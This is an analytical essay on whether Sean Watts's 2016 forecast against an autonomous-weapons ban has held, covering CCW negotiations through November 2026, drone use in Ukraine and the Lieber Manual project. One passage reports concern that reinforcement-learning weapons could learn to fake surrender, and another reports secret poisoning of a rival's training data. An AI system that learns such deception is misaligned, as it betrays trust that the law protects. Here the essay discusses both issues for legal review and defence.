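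Some writers would accept less than a ban. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* proposed limits on use modeled on the CCW's landmine rules, and *Warfare* (2026) also recommends reasonable boundaries on use, because some countries still refuse a ban. The evidence Watts gathered in 2015 supports this approach. Yet in 2016 he judged specific regulations and a ban equally unlikely. He could answer the landmine comparison by pointing out that negotiators restricted landmines after armies had laid them for decades and everyone knew how they harmed civilians. Limits are much harder to write when nobody knows how armies will use a weapon.

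The political scientist Frank Sauer, in *Stepping back from the brink*, thinks regulation is difficult but feasible. He expects new law to require meaningful human control over the use of force rather than prohibit a category of weapons. This is a serious challenge to Watts, whose theory concerns rules about named weapons. A duty of human control could apply to every weapon, as the general principles do, and states might accept it more readily.

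Watts's best reply would be to ask how strict the duty would be. Reeves and colleagues list several things an agreement might contain. It could merely affirm that existing law applies and that states must conduct weapons reviews, which would place little burden on armies. It could also specify what commanders must know before they use an autonomous weapon, or require a way for a person to override it. If it required a person to approve every attack, the weapon would lose its speed and its ability to work without communications, which are among the main reasons to want one. The failed submarine rules of 1936 required a similar sacrifice. A looser duty would be easier to accept, but each government could then decide for itself what "meaningful" requires. Watts thinks governments already have that freedom under the rule on unnecessary suffering.

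States would also struggle to verify one another's compliance. An inspector looking at a drone cannot tell whether a person will approve its attacks, because the difference may lie entirely in the software. Verification is not one of Watts's six traits, so this difficulty may support his forecast beyond what his theory alone provides.

### Whether early rules can work

Supporters of early regulation think delay has its own dangers. Reeves and colleagues argue that states lose much of their influence over a technology once it becomes cheap and widely available. Their example is the Islamic State, which adapted commercial drones to drop bombs and in 2017 carried out from 60 to more than 100 such attacks a month in Iraq and Syria. Renic, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, also supports acting early but thinks the best opportunity will likely come at "viability", when people expect a battle-ready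 version soon. Presumably, the danger is by then concrete enough to hold governments' attention, but armies do not yet depend on the weapon.

This argument exposes a tension in Watts's theory. A weapon that nobody has fielded should be easier to regulate, because no army has to give it up. But nobody knows how well it works either, and in 2016 Watts took that uncertainty as a reason to expect resistance to regulation. Fielding the weapon reduces the uncertainty but makes armies more attached to it, so regulation becomes easier on both counts only if the weapon disappoints.

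Watts could therefore reply to Renic that the moment of viability helps only if governments expect little from the weapon. They expected little from blinding lasers, but many expect a great deal from autonomous weapons. The moment may also be hard to recognize. Reeves and colleagues expect autonomous weapons to arrive gradually, as a wide range of devices. The Harpy had already passed that moment by 2016, and the other devices may each reach it at a different time.

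An early rule can also be useful even if it fails. The 1899 declaration on gas shells did not prevent gas warfare, but it gave later negotiators a precedent for stricter rules. Watts could accept this as well, because his forecast covers only the immediate future and the strictest of those rules came 94 years later.

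## Has his forecast held, and what has he worked on since?

By December 2026, states had not agreed to ban autonomous weapons or to adopt any other treaty rule specific to them. Watts's 2016 forecast has therefore held for ten years, probably longer than the immediate future he was willing to predict. But his main reason for it, that nobody knew how well the weapons would work, has weakened because armies have begun to find out in Ukraine.

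### Ten years of talks

Parties to the CCW created their formal expert group at their December 2016 review conference. At the next one, in December 2021, the ICRC and several campaign groups wanted them to start work on a treaty. Governments agreed only to keep talking, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021).

In 2023 they asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be (UN, 2025). This wording let governments discuss the contents of a treaty without acknowledging that they might want one. By December 2025 the group had a draft that provisionally described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. That is close to the American definition. But the GGE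 on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) provides that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so any government could still back out.

Support for new rules looked much stronger at the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots reported that 161 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024, and Stop Killer Robots (2025) counted 156 for another a year later. The second resolution asked CCW parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation". Yet in September 2025 only 42 states told the expert group that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so the vote counts probably overstate how many states would accept limits on their own forces.

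Russia also slowed the talks by contesting procedure. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reported that in November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules for the annual CCW meeting unless the other states restricted observers, so delegates met informally. The expert group still finished on time. Its chair told a UN preparatory committee that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. Løvold, who writes for the advocacy group Lex International and favors a treaty, called the report heavily watered down.

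### The November 2026 decision

The review conference of November 2026 was supposed to decide whether to open treaty negotiations. In October, 50 states, including France, Germany, Italy and Brazil, had called for a strict mandate to negotiate. An Irish-led plan would have given negotiators 25 days in 2027 and required a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

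The main military powers were mostly on the other side:

| State | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia | Objected to the agenda on the first day and refused formal negotiations |
| United States | Proposed five more years of talks, on optional guidelines |
| Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Turkey | Resisted binding rules, according to two EU diplomats |
| France | Wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts |
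| Germany | Wanted an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol |

Stanciuc (2026) reports these positions in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, drawing on Politico and NPR. France and Germany had both joined the October call for a mandate, so some of the support for a treaty was weaker than the counts suggest. China, by contrast, used a 2018 position paper to define autonomous weapons as only those that nobody can stop once they have started and that can learn beyond what people expect. That definition excludes almost everything armies now use.

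Løvold described how the text grew weaker. It began as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By the last night it proposed an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", and at about two in the morning it left open whether the instrument would be binding at all. It still included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia objected to both. By half past three the prohibitions were gone, and states were to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with a report due in 2028. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the countries that wanted rules had given way because they feared leaving with nothing.

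The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for a binding agreement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament affairs, called the result a "significant achievement", though she conceded that the glass was half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). This difference hardly matters for Watts's forecast, because the states have agreed to elaborate something of uncertain legal status and have not yet consented to a rule.

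### Does his theory explain the result?

Much of the pattern fits. Resistance came largely from states that build advanced weapons or expect to fight with them, which is the opposition an effective weapon should produce. Russia and the United States both want fewer limits on developing autonomous weapons, ABC News reported. Watts was also right to judge specific regulations as unlikely as a ban, since the proposals that failed in Geneva were not for a complete ban. Nunn, the legal consultant who wrote for the Lieber Institute in February 2026, described the approach then taking shape as a prohibition on machines that select and attack people without meaningful human control, with regulation of the rest. Russia and the United States would not accept this approach either.

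Other explanations would have produced the same forecast, though. More than 100 states wanted a new law, but the consensus rule allowed a few to stop them. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) cites the Guardian as noting that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. (The 2003 protocol on explosives left behind after a war is mostly about clearing them up.) Someone who knew this record but nothing about the traits of weapons could have correctly predicted in 2016 that there would be no treaty. Varella adds that Russian delegates have tried to obstruct campaigners' participation in other disarmament forums too, so part of Russia's behavior has little to do with autonomous weapons.

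Negotiations outside the CCW would be a better test, because no single government could block them. Løvold thinks supporters of a treaty must now go elsewhere, and Nunn had already suggested that a breakaway forum might be necessary, as it was for landmines. If a hundred states signed such a treaty and the United States, Russia and China stayed out, that result would fit Watts's theory fairly well, since the states with the most to lose would have refused. The theory would be in doubt if a major power fielding autonomous weapons in large numbers joined and kept to the rules.

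### Autonomous weapons in combat

Supporters and opponents of a ban now have a few real cases to argue over. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that autonomous drones probably first killed people in 2024, when a swarm of ten hit a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine and killed at least two soldiers. AI had identified the targets. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the area selected for such an attack, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Castellanos-Jankiewicz also attributes the deaths of three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 to a weapon of this kind.

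None of this proves that the weapons are especially effective. Kokhanovskyy makes drones, so he has a commercial interest in the claim, and two known deaths from ten machines are not obviously better than what human pilots achieve. His description should also worry a military lawyer, because a weapon that kills everyone in an area is lawful only if no civilians are there.

Accounts of how far the weapons have spread also differ. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC warned that they were "here – and spreading fast". ABC News reported in November that, according to activists, armies had in select instances used drones that strike independently, but had not rolled them out widely. Some of the difference probably comes from definitions, since the ICRC counts any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention,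 which would include many air defenses.

If the drones prove effective, the theory predicts stronger resistance to a ban than in 2016, because their effectiveness and deployment would both count against it. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, which suggests that the United States already expects a good deal from autonomous weapons. States might still accept limits on use, such as keeping autonomous weapons away from towns or restricting how long one may search for a target.

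Combat could also increase support for regulation, because campaigners against autonomous weapons are starting to have victims to point to, as campaigners against landmines did. Watts's theory doesn't firmly predict what happens when a weapon becomes both more useful and more hated, but judging by submarines, usefulness will probably outweigh hatred for the states that rely on the weapon most.

### The Lieber Manual

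One draft text in Geneva would have had states mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only where necessary. Watts has been working on a private version of that task, the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*. He leads the project with Michael Schmitt, who directed the Tallinn Manuals, and Klaudia Klonowska is its managing director. They want the manual to be a practical guide for commanders and legal advisers to how the law already applies when armies develop, field and use AI.

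The directors and drafters first met on January 15, 2025. Since then, partner institutions have held workshops on different areas of law. One in Copenhagen that January dealt with AI at sea, and another in Texas in May included AI companies. Others have covered cyber operations, state responsibility, and chemical, biological and nuclear materials. The project was originally called the West Point Manual, and Texas Tech University used that name in fall 2025. The institute has since renamed the project after itself. It expects the work to run into 2027, while the organizers of a workshop in Singapore gave 2028 as the date for the manual.

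Watts spoke at that workshop, on April 16 and 17, 2026. According to *AI Manual Workshop*, a report from the National University of Singapore's Centre for International Law, he argued that technology is developing faster than the legal frameworks around it. He explained that the project began with lethal autonomous weapons and then widened to other military AI, including tools that help people make decisions. Even a complete ban on autonomous weapons would not cover software that recommends targets to an officer, because the officer still decides. A lawyer who wants to help armies with the AI they use every day therefore has good reason to look beyond autonomous weapons.

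He singled out four difficulties: how people and machines work together, how to classify data, how to explain what an opaque system did, and how an enemy might exploit its weaknesses. The summary of his remarks includes no opinion on a ban and no revision of his old forecast. His most recent book, from 2023, is about the treaty that protects prisoners of war. Watts is also co-editor-in-chief of Articles of War, the institute's website, where Nunn published her case for early limits on autonomous weapons. Her views are her own, and the site does not select articles to fit an editorial agenda.

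### Deception, weapons reviews and data

The other speakers in Singapore were contributing to the project, not announcing what the manual will conclude, but their talks give a good idea of the problems it faces.

Dora Velenczei discussed perfidy, or treachery such as a false surrender, which requires an intent to betray the enemy's trust. She focused on weapons trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many actions and repeats those that earn a high score. If such a weapon earns points for destroying enemy vehicles and can send signals, it may learn that enemies hold their fire when it signals surrender. Nobody would have programmed this trick, and the commander might not know about it, so intent would be very hard to prove.

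The rules on protecting civilians would not necessarily cover this behavior either, because a drone that fakes surrender might hit only soldiers. Velenczei proposed a special review with four steps. Reviewers would check what signals the weapon can send, check whether its training rewards deception, have testers try to provoke deception, and require human oversight wherever the weapon handles signs of protected status, such as medical symbols. The first check looks the most useful, since a weapon that cannot signal surrender cannot fake it. A weapon that can devise treachery by itself also gives lawyers a reason to revisit the idea of a perfidious weapon, which experts abandoned in the 1970s.

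Ordinary weapons reviews have a related problem. Anviksha Pachori pointed out that some autonomous systems keep changing after an army fields them, so a weapon that passed review may no longer behave as it did in the tests. Jonathan Kwik, one of the manual's drafters, argued that lawyers should examine design, training and testing as well as the moment of attack. Article 36 covers new weapons, but it leaves open whether a software update makes an old weapon new. An expert manual can try to answer that without a new treaty, although armies would still have to decide which updates are large enough to matter.

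A more basic question is whether the law of war protects data. It protects civilian "objects", a word that traditionally meant physical things such as buildings. If data is not an object, an army could argue that wiping a hospital's records is not an attack on a civilian object. Thanapat Chatinakrob suggested giving data the same protection as physical infrastructure when the two do a comparable job. Samuel White described how a state could secretly corrupt, perhaps in peacetime, the data that a rival uses to train its weapons, so that the weapons later mistake their targets. He found that existing rules on sovereignty, intervention and the use of force give only partial guidance.

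Speakers also disagreed about who is responsible when a machine kills unlawfully. Mun-eon Park noted that commanders answer for their subordinates, but a machine is not legally a subordinate. Drexx Laggui replied with an invented case in which an autonomous weapon kills civilians within milliseconds, arguing that investigators could still trace the error through purchasing, testing, deployment and command decisions. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks new law is most needed here, with rules that do not depend on what any individual intended. Laggui's method would identify the people who made the decisions, but it wouldn't show that any of them had committed a crime.

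### Why the manual will not be binding

The Lieber Manual's drafters follow the list of sources in Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, under which the writings of legal experts are only an aid to working out what the law is. No state has to obey the manual, and its drafters do not claim to be creating law.

The manual could still be influential, and the main objection to expert manuals concerns that influence. A military lawyer with an hour to advise a commander may well treat a printed rule as the law, even if it is only one reading of a disputed treaty. If enough armies do this, a small group of experts will have shaped the law without the consent of the states it binds. The choice of experts therefore matters a great deal. The partners the Lieber Institute has named in its project news are in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Singapore, and several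 belong to the American military. Participants in Singapore said the manual had to reflect the practice of Southeast Asian states to be legitimate.

Watts has a reasonable reply. He told the workshop that the project aims to include a broad range of reasonable legal views rather than promote one position. Drafts go through editorial review and a "red team" that looks for faults, and the organizers plan to consult outside experts and states. Governments can also reject a rule they dislike, and their objections would help to show what the law is. Much depends on which governments take part, because if Russia and China ignored the consultation, it would provide little evidence of whether they accept the result.

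The reply has a drawback, because lawyers already read the general principles in conflicting ways. A manual that lists several reasonable readings will describe this disagreement accurately but may not resolve it for the commander. Choosing a single reading would make the manual more useful but also easier to accuse of making law. Zhixiong Huang, another speaker in Singapore, thought a new treaty was necessary because existing law leaves gaps in responsibility and compliance. But he also expected divisions among the major military powers to make a treaty politically difficult, much as Watts had forecast ten years earlier.
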